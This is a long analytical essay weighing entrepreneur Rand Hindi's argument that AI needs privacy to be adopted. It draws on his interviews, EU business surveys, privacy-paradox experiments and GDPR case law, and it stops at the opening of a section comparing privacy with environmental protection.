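# Rand Hindi's case that AI needs privacy to be trusted and widely adopted

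## Who is Rand Hindi, and what does he claim about privacy and AI?

Rand Hindi is a French-Lebanese entrepreneur who co-founded Snips and Zama, which sold ways to use personal data while keeping it hidden. Since at least 2016, he has argued that people and businesses will not give AI the personal data it needs to be useful unless that data stays private by design. A product is private by design if it is built so that its makers cannot see users' data, so a promise not to misuse the data is not enough.

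### Career and commercial interest

Hindi earned a doctorate in bioinformatics at University College London, where he applied AI to DNA, and started Snips in Paris in 2013. The company's early product was an iPhone assistant that learned its user's habits, including details such as the name of a favourite coffee shop. According to Digital Trends' *Loose lips won't sink Snips, a new Siri competitor that promises privacy*, the app stored what it learned on the phone, where even the Snips team couldn't read it. This approach is called on-device processing. The AI runs on the user's phone or speaker, so the data never reaches a company's server.

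By 2017 Snips had switched from serving consumers to selling voice software to device makers. The software recognised and interpreted speech without connecting to the cloud, according to Speech Technology's *The 2017 Speech Industry Luminaries* (2017). In *The $120 trillion unlock*, a 2026 interview with DefiLlama, a site that covers digital assets, Hindi blamed the switch on the large platforms, which he said had blocked the access Snips needed to compete with their assistants. The speaker maker Sonos bought Snips in November 2019 for about $37.5 million, according to Sonos' *Addition of talent and technology that will elevate the voice experience*.

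While running Snips, Hindi sat on the French Digital Council, a public body that studies how digital technology affects society and the state. He led its "AI and Jobs" taskforce, according to Team Digitale's *Rand Hindi* (2017), a profile on an Italian government site. The Council's December 2017 member list gave his subjects as artificial intelligence and privacy (CNNum, 2017).

In 2020 Hindi and the cryptographer Pascal Paillier launched Zama, which builds software for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). FHE lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so only the user can read the result. Investors have put $150 million into the company, most recently at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Rand Hindi (CEO of Zama)*, podcastalpha's newsletter summary of a 2026 podcast.

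Hindi therefore had a product to sell each time he made the case for privacy, and he has been open about it. In a 2018 VentureBeat interview, *Alexa alternatives have a secret weapon*, he said his goal was to "destroy Alexa", Amazon's voice assistant, and that privacy would be "the major differentiator". His commercial interest does not make the claim false, but his forecasts of demand need support from someone else, and his admissions that demand is weak deserve more weight than the forecasts.

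### The argument of 2016

Hindi gave the fullest early version of his argument in *What I know about privacy and AI*, a November 2016 interview with Wamda, a site about start-ups in the Middle East. He begins by saying that an AI assistant needs personal data to be useful. If someone asks for a good Japanese restaurant near their hotel, for example, the assistant has to read their email to find out which hotel. Hindi says it also needs their chat messages, location, calendar and social networks.

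If Snips gathered all the data an assistant collects on its own servers, Hindi said, the company would become "the prime target for every hacker and government on the planet". So privacy was more than an ethical matter for Snips. People had to feel safe about that data, and Hindi thought they could not feel safe without privacy.

Hindi's argument is weak where it moves from data being stored on a central server to users feeling uneasy. A central store of data may well attract attackers, but its users can still feel comfortable because they trust the company or never think about it. Hindi's own experience hints at this. He told Wamda that non-technical people usually asked first whether the assistant would be clever enough to beat Siri, and worried about privacy once he had explained what the assistant would need to know.

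Hindi said that some big companies wanted people to believe they had to trade privacy for AI, which he called false. He argued that those companies failed to protect data because their business models required access to it. Snips charged other firms for its technology, so it did not need that access. Hindi suggested that companies could also earn money from membership fees or from app recommendations generated on the phone itself. He said people were willing to pay for privacy, and cited messaging apps and password managers.

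Hindi proposed doing as much of the computing as possible on the user's device, so that a thief who wanted the data of a hundred million people would have to break into a hundred million phones. He also proposed computing on encrypted data. With both in place, he said, a company has no reason to access users' data. In 2016, though, only on-device processing was practical. Hindi later described the homomorphic encryption of those years as too slow, too limited and too complicated for general use. Whether the trade-off was really false then depended on how good an assistant could be running only on a phone.

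By 2022 Hindi thought that even advertising could work on encrypted data. In Around The Coin's *Episode 436 Rand Hindi CEO of Zama*, a podcast interview, he used Facebook as an example. Facebook would match advertisements to encrypted profiles, and the user's device would decrypt the results. Facebook would not know whom it had selected or what it had shown them. Only firms that sell the data itself would lose, and Hindi had no sympathy for them. This complicates the explanation he gave in 2016. If an advertising company can make money without readable data, its business model alone does not explain why it keeps the data readable. Other reasons might be the cost of switching to encryption or the fact that nobody insists on it.

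### "People shouldn't care about privacy"

Hindi also told Wamda that people shouldn't care about privacy, meaning that they should be able to take it for granted. The line later became the title of an essay on Zama's website, and the essay was updated in November 2023.

In 1999, aged 14, Hindi helped a friend build a social network with profile pages, photo albums and private messages. It became popular with teenagers. A couple of years later, someone at school began to bully him. Hindi went into the site's database, read the bully's private conversations, and found enough embarrassing material to blackmail him into stopping. He calls this fundamentally wrong and says it made him vow to protect people's privacy online.

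In the story, the person who ran the service could read the messages, and one day he had a motive to do so. No hacker or government was involved. A promise not to look would have given little protection, because the boy who made it would have broken it. The story is much weaker as evidence about adoption, because the teenagers had joined the site and written to each other on it with no protection from the people who built it.

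Hindi then turns to the history of the web. The original protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted, which mattered little while people went online to read public pages but became a problem when they began to communicate privately. HTTPS now encrypts data between the user and the website, and Hindi says it covers over 80% of internet traffic. But the website still decrypts the data to work on it. According to Hindi, the surveillance documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that governments had simply asked service providers for the data.

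Hindi's proposed successor is "HTTPZ". The browser would encrypt a request with a key that never leaves the user's device. The website would compute on the encrypted request, using FHE, and send back an encrypted answer for the browser to decrypt. The Z stands for "zero trust", as Hindi explained in Console's *Homomorphic encryption* (2022), a podcast for software developers, and the browser would manage the keys so that nobody had to think about them. Hindi hopes HTTPZ will become a standard. He writes that people would then stop caring about privacy because the protocol would guarantee it.

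On the same podcast he said that most consumers had already given up on privacy, and that they were right not to worry about it because companies should guarantee it for them. He told Console that the demand came from companies, which wanted to use data but were exposed to hackers, government requests and scandal when they stored it. In 2016 he had described nervous users as driving the spread of privacy, but by this account businesses adopt it to get rid of a liability.

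### Three readings of the claim

"AI needs privacy to be adopted" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The claim that AI needs privacy can mean that AI will not spread widely without it, which is the mass-adoption reading. Hindi stated this most plainly in 2018, when he told VentureBeat that "the only way a billion people will have a voice assistant" was for those assistants to guarantee privacy. He came close to it again in a 2024 interview with Maddyness, a start-up news site, saying that one can't imagine AI on a global scale without the means to protect people's data. His remark in Circle's *The Intersection of AI & Blockchain with Rand Hindi of Zama*, also from 2024, is vaguer. He says that if the internet is to scale, "at some point, we have to deal with privacy", which sets no date and could mean long after everyone has signed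 up. The 2018 version is the easiest to test, because a billion people using assistants whose makers can read their requests would refute it.

A narrower version, the sensitive-data reading, is that people will happily ask a machine for a song or the weather but hold back when it needs access to their email, their medical records or an always-on microphone. The restaurant example from 2016 fits this reading best, because it is about how much information the assistant needs. In another part of the VentureBeat interview, which also fits, Hindi said that privacy had to come before assistants could make much use of personal health data. The history of HTTP fits as well, because public pages worked well without encryption. Testing this version requires evidence of what people withhold from AI, which a count of users does not provide.

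The third version, the deserved-trust reading, is that people's trust in AI is well placed only if the provider cannot see their data. The story of the school bully supports this reading, and so does Hindi's view that consumers are right to stop worrying and companies are obliged to protect them anyway. Adoption figures cannot refute it, because it makes no prediction about behaviour. Whether trust is deserved depends on what a provider, or someone who breaks into its servers, is able to do.

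Hindi's favourite precedent, encrypted messaging, shows why it helps to keep the three apart. In Bankless' *The Holy Grail of Crypto Privacy* (2025), a podcast about digital assets, he said that nobody had asked for private text messages until apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp offered the same service with encryption, and that people would not go back afterwards. But text messages were already widely used without encryption, and people had sent plenty of sensitive information in them. The example shows that people will accept privacy when they give up nothing to get it, but not that they refuse to go without it.

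### What Hindi says in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Hindi told Maddyness that Zama would start with blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, because FHE was not yet fast enough for AI. He still thought AI would probably bring in most of the company's revenue within ten years.

Hindi's tone then changed. In December 2025, he told Bankless that "nobody really cares about privacy" because most of a person's life is not on public view in the first place. In January 2026, in Around The Coin's *The Future of Hardware and Software Integration*, he said Zama had recentred on blockchain because people already trust Google with AI and the cloud. Zama has an AI product, he said, but "there's just no demand". He similarly told DefiLlama that his technology is a "supplement" for consumer AI but a "painkiller" for finance on a blockchain.

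Hindi was bluntest in a May 2026 interview with The Big Whale, a publication for financial institutions, titled *The agentic boom is the product manager's revenge on the developer*. Private AI for businesses, he said, "sounds compelling on paper, but in practice nobody really cares". He said nobody refuses to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on privacy grounds. When Zama buys Claude for its staff, the contract forbids Anthropic to train models on Zama's data. The remaining risk is that someone steals data from Anthropic's servers. Hindi called that "a cybersecurity problem, not a privacy problem", and said it does not worry executives.

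In 2016, Hindi argued that people needed privacy to feel safe because of that same risk, that a central server draws hackers. He still thinks the risk exists and that FHE would remove it, but he no longer thinks the risk stops anyone from using AI. He was the best-known advocate of the mass-adoption reading and no longer supports it, at least where the provider is a large company that customers already trust. He has also withdrawn much of his support for the sensitive-data reading, since businesses send Claude their prompts "without a second thought".

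Hindi sells encryption, so his report that AI customers don't want it goes against part of his own interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. But by January 2026 Zama was about to auction its own token, and the contrast between no demand in AI and "insane" demand in blockchain suited the company well. His messaging example also suggests a limit to the report: if nobody asked for encrypted texts until someone offered them at no extra trouble, then the lack of demand from AI customers proves little while no one can offer them an equally good model that runs on encrypted data.

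Hindi applies the same division to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He told The Big Whale that FHE can hide an agent's instructions from the company that runs the model, but that nobody cares about that today either. Privacy starts to matter when the agent leaves the provider's systems to make a payment, place a trade or deal with another agent. Anyone can watch those transactions on a public blockchain and work out the strategy behind them, whether a person or a program placed the order.

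Hindi now applies his old argument to finance. In the podcast that podcastalpha summarised, he says there is "no chance" of trillions moving onto blockchains until someone solves confidentiality. He also told Around The Coin in 2026 that consumers still shouldn't have to care about privacy, which should be cheap and well hidden enough that they never notice it.

Hindi's idea of privacy has loosened over time. Zama's blockchain software lets the issuer of a digital currency give itself the power to decrypt customers' transactions to comply with anti-money-laundering laws. Hindi said in the same interview that the aim here is perhaps to hide data "from random people on the internet" while letting the issuer see it. Such a currency is not private by design by the standard of his essay, because the company that provides it can read its users' data. Hindi's defence is that banks already work this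 way, since a bank can see a customer's account but the customer's neighbours can't.

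## Do people and businesses hold back from AI because of privacy?

In 2018 Hindi predicted that a billion people would have a voice assistant only if the assistants guaranteed privacy. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. ChatGPT is not private by design, because OpenAI's servers process users' messages in readable form.

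Hindi's claim is false if it means that AI needs privacy to be widely adopted. He could say that he was talking about voice assistants, which put a microphone in people's homes, while ChatGPT began as a text service. His argument still applies to ChatGPT, because he based it on how much an assistant has to know about its user, and people can type their secrets as easily as say them.

Hindi also told Wamda in 2016 that people were willing to pay for privacy. ChatGPT doesn't give its users that privacy, yet more than 100 million people now pay for it, according to OpenAI figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Some of them might pay extra for privacy, but they don't insist on it before paying for AI.

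### Who uses AI and who doesn't

Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely, even within one country and one year. Destatis, Germany's statistics office, found that 42% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, according to *Nutzung generativer KI-Tools steigt deutlich* (2026). A week earlier, Rhein-Zeitung's *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) put the figure at four in five.

Part of the gap may come from the period each survey covers. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts only people who used generative AI in the three months before the survey. By that measure, about a third of people in the EU used it in 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. In Bulgaria, half of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 8% of those aged 55 to 74.

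These numbers don't show why the others stay away. Older people may worry more about privacy, or they may have less use for a chatbot. Measuring trust wouldn't settle the question either, because people distrust AI for many reasons. For example, the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, describes Europeans as cautious about AI and robots at work, particularly over jobs, and encryption wouldn't ease the fear of losing a job to a chatbot.

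### Why firms don't use AI

The evidence on businesses is better, because Eurostat asks firms why they don't use AI. Its 2025 survey covered about 157,000 firms with at least ten employees, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), and 20% of them used AI. Statistik Austria (2026), Austria's statistics office, reported that 86% of the firms not using AI had never considered it. Only the other 14% gave reasons, and each could give several.

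| Reason for not using AI | Share of all EU firms without AI | Share of those that had considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 8% | 53.6% |
| Data protection and privacy | 7% | 52.7% |
| Cost | 5% | 38.4% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 3% | 17.8% |

The middle column comes from Statistik Austria. The right-hand column comes from the AI Council at BCCI, except for the cost figure, which AI World reported.

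Privacy is the third most cited reason, just behind legal uncertainty and well ahead of cost. More than half of the firms that considered AI but do not use it cite privacy, but that group is small, so those citing privacy make up only about 6% of all EU firms. This is weaker support for Hindi than "more than half" suggests. Many of these firms also named other obstacles, so private AI alone might not have persuaded them to use it.

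The low figure for usefulness is misleading because Eurostat records reasons only from firms that have considered AI, and a firm that sees no use for it probably never does. Surveys of all non-users produce different results. KMU Forschung Austria (2026), a research institute for small businesses, surveyed Austrian firms in information and consulting. Of those that neither used AI nor planned to, 52% saw no relevance or application for it, and 30% had not looked into it. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, IAW (2026), an economic research institute, likewise found that non-users with no plans to adopt AI mainly saw nothing to use it for. They also cited privacy and data security, among other reasons.

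In the Austrian survey, privacy mattered most to firms that already used AI or planned to. Of these firms, 46% cited worries about breaching data protection, 39% legal uncertainty and 34% a lack of expertise. This suggests that many firms run into the privacy problem after deciding to use AI.

Differences by company size support the same conclusion. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that among firms with more than 250 employees, 9.3% cited privacy as a reason for not using AI and 10.3% cited a lack of expertise. The gap was wider among medium-sized firms, at 8.0% and 10.5%. Privacy therefore matters more relative to expertise in large firms, yet 55% of them use AI, compared with 17% of small firms. Large companies have lawyers who notice the privacy risk, but those lawyers can also negotiate a contract to deal with it, as Zama did with Anthropic.

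Worry about privacy has grown alongside adoption. Among firms that had considered AI but held off, the share citing privacy rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025. Over the same year, the share of EU firms using AI rose from 13% to 20%, though Eurostat had also slightly widened its definition of AI. The increase in worry may only mean that less worried firms adopted AI and left the group. In Germany, adoption then rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

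In Eurostat's survey, firms tick a box about "violation of data protection and privacy", which covers both the fear of a fine and the fear that the AI provider will read company secrets. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, separated these worries in a survey of German businesses. It found that 48% complained of strict data-protection requirements, while 39% feared that data would fall into the wrong hands, which is the worry Hindi described in 2016. That worry is common, but legal uncertainty and missing know-how each troubled more businesses, at 53%.

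Outright bans on AI at work seem to be rare, at least in Germany. Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Anwendungen nur in wenigen Firmen verboten* that only a few firms forbid AI tools, and that companies now ask how to control AI rather than whether to use it. However, IAW found that firms in Baden-Württemberg only partly support their use of generative AI with training or formal rules, and small firms do so less often than large ones.

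### What people say and what they do

Zama commissioned a survey of more than a thousand developers in the UK and the US, and its chief operating officer, Jeremy Bradley, wrote up the results for the technology site Silicon Republic. 53% of the developers saw AI as a significant threat to privacy, nearly as many as the 55% who named cybercrime. 72% thought existing regulation was not equipped for the future, and 98% wanted immediate action on future privacy concerns.

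These answers measure worry, and a worried developer may still use AI every day. Developers' opinions also don't show what their customers will buy. And when 98% of people agree with something, the question was probably hard to answer any other way. The survey is decent evidence that people who build software take the risk seriously, which is relevant to whether AI deserves trust, but it isn't evidence that the risk slows adoption.

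Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. One of the best-known experiments on it began in 2014, when MIT launched a project to get its undergraduates to try Bitcoin. According to Stanford News (2017), 3,108 students took part. They received some of the currency and chose one of four digital wallets, which differed in how well they protected privacy. The researchers had recorded how much each student said they cared about privacy.

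Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, tested what led students to act against their stated privacy preferences. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students adopted, often in sharp contrast with what they had said about privacy. Students offered free pizza for their friends' email addresses were much less likely to protect their friends' privacy than students asked without the offer. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy also made students less careful. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

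The effect of the reassuring information conflicts most with Hindi's argument that people can't feel safe without real privacy. In the experiment, a few reassuring words were enough to make people feel safe, even though they added no protection. If a company can make its customers feel safe with a paragraph of text, it has little commercial reason to pay for encryption.

The effect of the list order supports Hindi's case better. If people take whichever option is easiest to pick, they will also take a private product when it is the easiest. This fits Hindi's view that people shouldn't have to care about privacy, which leaves the responsibility to whoever designs the options. The experiment therefore supports his approach to spreading privacy, but it undermines his reason for thinking that AI can't be widely adopted without it.

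The students may still have been sincere about privacy. Someone can value privacy in general and correctly judge that a friend's university email address is not much of a secret. People also can't easily act on their preferences when they don't know what a company will do with their data, or when every available service collects it.

Behaviour also changes with the setting. The blog post *Why Do We Share Our Personal Data?*, from socialscience.international, contrasts the MIT students with people in China applying for loans online, whom the economist Huan Tang studied in 2020. The borrowers guarded their data more carefully, and the post suggests they did so because they felt less protected against misuse. They may also have done so because a loan application asks for more sensitive details than a Bitcoin giveaway does. If so, the comparison supports the sensitive-data reading of Hindi's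 claim, but only weakly, because the two groups also differ in country, age and purpose.

### Snips as a test case

Snips set out to show that a private assistant could beat Alexa in the market. In 2018 it announced Snips AIR, a home voice assistant that would do all its processing on the device and go on sale at the end of 2019. Ngo reports in *French Startup Snips Unveils Blockchain-Based AI Voice Assistant for Smart Homes* that the company was working on a smart speaker called AIR Base and a portable microphone called AIR Satellite. Several devices around the house would work together as one assistant, without sending anyone's voice to the cloud. Independent developers would sell apps for it through a blockchain-based store, and customers would pay in Snips's own digital tokens, which the company planned to sell to the public.

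Snips had 60 employees at the time and had raised €22 million. Analysts expected companies to sell 56 million smart speakers that year, with Amazon and Google leading the market. Sonos bought Snips in November 2019, just before AIR's planned launch, and AIR never went on sale. Sonos used Snips's technology for Sonos Voice Control, which came out in 2022. It processes music and speaker commands on the speaker itself and is available on speakers that also offer Alexa.

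So Hindi's technology reached people's living rooms, but as a feature for playing music, next to the product he had wanted to destroy. This did not test his 2016 argument, which was about assistants that read email and calendars, because an assistant that only plays music needs little private information.

Consumers never had the chance to buy AIR, so we can't conclude that they rejected privacy. Snips was a small company competing with two of the largest in the world, and it had tied its speaker to a blockchain and a token sale, which might have put people off however private the speaker was. Either problem could have made a company fail even if people wanted its product.

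The sale to Sonos is also weak evidence in the other direction, because a speaker maker might want on-device voice control for reasons unrelated to privacy. On-device software works without an internet connection, which Speech Technology named as an advantage in cars, and Snips let manufacturers pay for its software once instead of renting it. Having its own voice control also keeps a company like Sonos from depending entirely on Amazon and Google, which sell their own speakers.

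### Wide but shallow use

Hindi's best remaining defence is that people use AI widely but keep their most sensitive data away from it. A hospital that drafts its newsletter with ChatGPT but never gives it patient files counts as an AI user, just as a law firm that pastes in every contract does. GLOBSEC US Foundation (2026) makes a similar point about the Eurostat figures, which record whether a firm uses certain AI tools but not how much or how deeply.

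There is good evidence that many firms use AI only lightly. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) found that 57% of German firms use AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier, but nine in ten firms say they are only at the beginning. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) found that 59% of German firms using AI create images, video or audio with it, while only 27% use it to automate workflows or decisions.

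Privacy is probably not the main reason businesses hold back from AI. Large firms across the EU are the most likely to cite privacy as an obstacle, yet among German AI users with at least 250 employees, the share that automates workflows or decisions rises to 44%. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which firms that use AI sparingly or not at all most often named a lack of skills, followed by concerns about data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. AI World cites McKinsey Global Institute research in the US, where 90% of organisations invest in AI but fewer than 40% see a tangible effect on their results. McKinsey attributes this to firms adding AI to old ways of working instead of redesigning the work.

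Still, privacy comes up too often to dismiss. It was the most common problem among the Austrian consulting and information firms that were using AI or planning to. These firms handle client data as part of their work, and although they went ahead anyway, some may well keep client files out of AI. Hindi recently remarked that businesses send Claude their prompts without hesitation, which suggests that privacy isn't holding them back. He may be right about the prompts they send, but providers can't see the prompts that businesses decide not to write.

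Surveys that ask firms about obstacles to using AI can't measure how much data they hold back, because a firm can worry about privacy and still upload everything. A better test would be to give some firms a model whose provider can't see their data, give others an equally good ordinary model, and compare what data each group is willing to share with it.

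## Why does Hindi call privacy a fundamental right, and what should the law do?

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Illegal in Europe Next Year?*, a 2017 article for Entrepreneur magazine, Hindi argued that if privacy is a fundamental right, companies owe it even to people who would happily use AI without it. The article was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

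### From wartime files to the GDPR

Hindi traces Europe's concern for privacy to the Second World War, when he says the French and German governments used centralised files on citizens to target and deport Jews and other minorities. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights followed in 1948 and included an article on privacy. The Declaration led to privacy laws in many European countries, and demand for one set of rules across the continent prompted the GDPR. Hindi concludes that companies have ignored "a fundamental human right" for 70 years, or since about the time of the Declaration.

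The wartime files show why a promise not to misuse data offers little protection. Someone who gives their details to an honest office can't know who will run it ten years later. Hindi learned something similar as a teenager, when he read a bully's messages on a site he had helped build for fun.

Governments held the wartime files, but Hindi's complaint is about companies. He connects the two in Zama's *People should not care about privacy*, where he argues that governments now get people's data by asking the companies that hold it. Those companies would have little to hand over if they couldn't read the data.

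The GDPR protects a weaker right than this argument calls for. Hindi wrote that it forces companies to follow "Privacy by Design principles", but the law requires less than he means by private by design. Companies must adopt safeguards, such as collecting no more data than a service needs, but they can comply and still read what their users send.

### The four rules that were supposed to stop AI

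Hindi said four principles in the GDPR made it "virtually impossible to do AI as commonly practiced". More than half of German firms now use AI, so his warning was wrong as a forecast, for reasons that differ by principle.

The first rule was explicit consent. A person's voice is personal data, Hindi wrote, so a speaker that listens to a room should in theory ask everyone there before it sends their voices to the cloud. He gave the example of a Google Home that had to ask each of a host's ten dinner guests. He proposed processing speech on the device, which he said would avoid the need for consent. Snips sold this technology, so the rule would have burdened its rivals but not Snips. In the month the law took effect, Cap Digital's *Living Things* (2018) reported a talk in which Hindi predicted that people would be able to talk to two or three billion objects by 2021.

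Cloud-based voice assistants stayed on sale in Europe even though they don't ask guests for consent. Consent is only one of six legal grounds on which the GDPR lets a company process personal data; others include carrying out a contract and the company's "legitimate interests". CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, published a white paper on voice assistants, *On the Record*, with a chapter of practical GDPR cases, which would have made little sense if the law had ruled the assistants out. But a smart speaker can still pick up the voices of guests who never agreed to it.

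Hindi also worried about how AI companies would honor the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but it may already have used the data to train a model, and Hindi thought traces of it might survive in the neural network. Retraining the model without that person's data would be expensive, so he hoped for algorithms that could "unlearn" particular inputs.

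Wallace and Castro (2018), in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, feared that erasing data could make an AI system less accurate or break it. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the EU to loosen the GDPR. Their fear seems overstated for neural networks, which keep working after someone deletes the files they learned from. Hindi's question about what remains inside the network after deletion is harder to answer, but companies have trained far larger models since 2017 without waiting for an answer.

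Hindi was most enthusiastic about data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, much as people keep their phone number when they change networks. He predicted that users would leave a company that behaved badly and take their data with them. The company would then have less data to train its AI on, its rivals would have more, and the gap between them would grow exponentially. Wallace and Castro disliked most of the GDPR but agreed that portability would help competition. They worried, however, about the cost of supplying very large data sets.

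There has been no such exodus from the big platforms. Hindi's mechanism is also flawed because moving data to a new provider only copies it. The old provider keeps its copy unless the user also asks for deletion, and any model it has already trained on the data stays the same. A year after the GDPR took effect, Chivot and Castro wrote in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, another report from the Center, that the law had reduced competition in some markets, such as online advertising.

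The last rule was algorithm transparency. Hindi wrote that Europeans would have a "right to explanation" when a machine made a decision about them, so they could go to court if they suspected bias. He thought this would "effectively prohibit the use of deep learning", the method behind most modern AI, because nobody could explain how a neural network reached its answer. He looked to researchers to solve this before AI entered fields such as medicine and law.

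The right turned out to be narrower than that, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. It doesn't cover most uses of deep learning, such as recognising speech or translating a menu.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what companies must tell people in those serious cases, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the system used it. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh that objection against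 the customer's right to an explanation.

A company can give that kind of answer about a neural network without understanding its inner workings. It can raise the applicant's income by €200, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Changing one detail at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Still, the method serves the purpose Hindi described, because an applicant who learns that a different postcode would have secured the contract has evidence to take to court.

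### Does the GDPR hurt European AI?

The Center for Data Innovation's objections went well beyond Hindi's four rules. Wallace and Castro argued that human review of automated decisions would cancel much of the saving from using AI, and that limits on using data for new purposes would stop companies from experimenting. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and weigh most heavily on small firms. Wallace and Castro predicted that an unreformed GDPR would condemn Europe to "second-tier status" in AI.

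Chivot and Castro estimated that complying with the GDPR would initially cost the world's 500 largest companies $7.8 billion, and that the law had eliminated up to 39,000 jobs by reducing venture investment in European start-ups. They also pointed out that lawmakers had drafted the GDPR before most people had heard of machine learning.

Europe did fall behind in AI, but Hindi blamed money and experience, telling The Big Whale in May 2026, "This isn't a privacy question." He said the best AI tools are mostly American and that he had never seen a company choose a worse product because it was European. By his rough figures, Americans had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and Europe a few hundred million.

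The GDPR may have widened that investment gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Even the $7.8 billion is small beside the sums Hindi mentioned, and it includes American companies, which must also follow the GDPR when they serve Europeans. Wallace and Castro partly answer this by arguing that European firms depend more on European data, so the rules hurt them more.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, whose priorities are very different from the Center's, also criticizes human review. In Schneier on Security's *Don't Entrust Your Secrets to AI* (2026), he says that the idea of a human reviewing an AI's decisions "doesn't make any sense", because there are too many decisions and they are often too fast or complex. His example is Google's AI summaries of search results, which the GDPR doesn't require anyone to review. Checking a refused loan at the applicant's request is a much smaller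 job, though a reviewer who can't follow the model's reasoning may simply approve its answer.

The Center also says that the GDPR's limits on AI do nothing to protect consumers. Whether that is true depends on what counts as harm. Wallace and Castro want the law to address only harm to consumers. They would let companies reuse data without fresh consent unless the new use posed a significant risk or passed the data to another company. Hindi's wartime example is a good reply, because the people who compile a register in peacetime may see no significant risk in it. Taken to its limit, though, his example would count against every central record, including a hospital's. Society needs some of these records, so the law has to weigh their benefits against a danger that may never arise.

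The EU has moved some way towards the Center's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of reforms, the Digital Omnibus, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. One proposed change to the GDPR would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests, instead of consent, to train AI on personal data.

### Privacy technology as a way around the law

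Hindi welcomed the GDPR because it would give people control over their data, break up digital monopolies and make companies respect privacy as a right. He also had technology that would help companies comply. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, are more suspicious of such technology, arguing that companies can use encryption and similar tools to move data outside the reach of privacy law while still profiting from the data. They don't claim that the tools give no protection.

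Their main example of encryption is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies wanted to know whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. They used private set intersection, which finds matches between two encrypted lists without either side handing over its full list. Google said that neither it nor its partners could see the other's personally identifiable information. The deal still let Google connect people's online activity with their shop purchases and use the result to sell advertising.

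Privacy tools can also make regulators' work harder. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google asked it to prioritize these tools, and said they would make it hard for companies to show that their data sets met the Act's requirements. Encrypted messaging likewise saves a company from having to answer demands for messages, because the company has no readable copies.

Hindi recommended on-device processing for the dinner-party problem as a way to escape the consent rule, which is avoidance in just this sense. But the rule exists because a company might collect the guests' voices, and with on-device processing the company never does. In the Mastercard deal, encryption hid the raw data, yet the companies still learned what they wanted to know. A regulator should therefore ask who can read the result, which with FHE is only the user.

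The encrypted advertising Hindi has described could still manipulate the people who saw it. Strong privacy can also make it harder to enforce transparency, which Hindi welcomed too. For example, it would be harder for an outsider to check whether the system showed women worse job offers, because nobody could examine the results without the users' help.

### Surveillance and "clear rules"

Hindi takes his firmest legal position on government access to encrypted data. In his essay for Zama, he says governments in the 1990s pressed telecom companies to build in a "backdoor", a secret way to decrypt messages. Researchers replied that any backdoor for the US government would eventually let in other governments too. Hindi says people finally accepted this and the US government backed down.

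Governments have continued to seek access to encrypted messages. The Conversation (2025) describes a French proposal that would have let the state add a hidden "ghost" participant to any encrypted chat. Legislators removed it after civil liberties and security experts objected.

Zama faces a version of this problem itself. In its blockchain system, 13 organisations each hold part of the decryption key, and about two thirds of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. When Bankless asked what would happen if a government ordered them to decrypt data, Hindi said spreading the organisations across the US, Europe and Asia would force governments to act together. He admitted that this was possible.

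Bankless also asked about the US prosecution of people who build privacy tools. Hindi said it would be nicer to have "clear rules to go by". Zama lets the companies that use its software decide how to comply with the law. It was also considering a way to shut down applications that people obviously used for illegitimate purposes, while letting users withdraw their money. A government could then press Zama to use that power.

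These answers don't fit well with the 2017 article, in which Hindi wanted the law to make companies respect privacy rather than let them choose how much to offer.

### Is privacy like clean air?

Some writers compare privacy with the environment. The Next Web's *What advocates for internet privacy can learn from Greta Thunberg* (2020) compares the fight for privacy to the fight against climate change. Maciej Cegłowski's *The New Wilderness* (2019) develops the comparison more fully and credits the legal scholars Hirsch and Froomkin with earlier versions.

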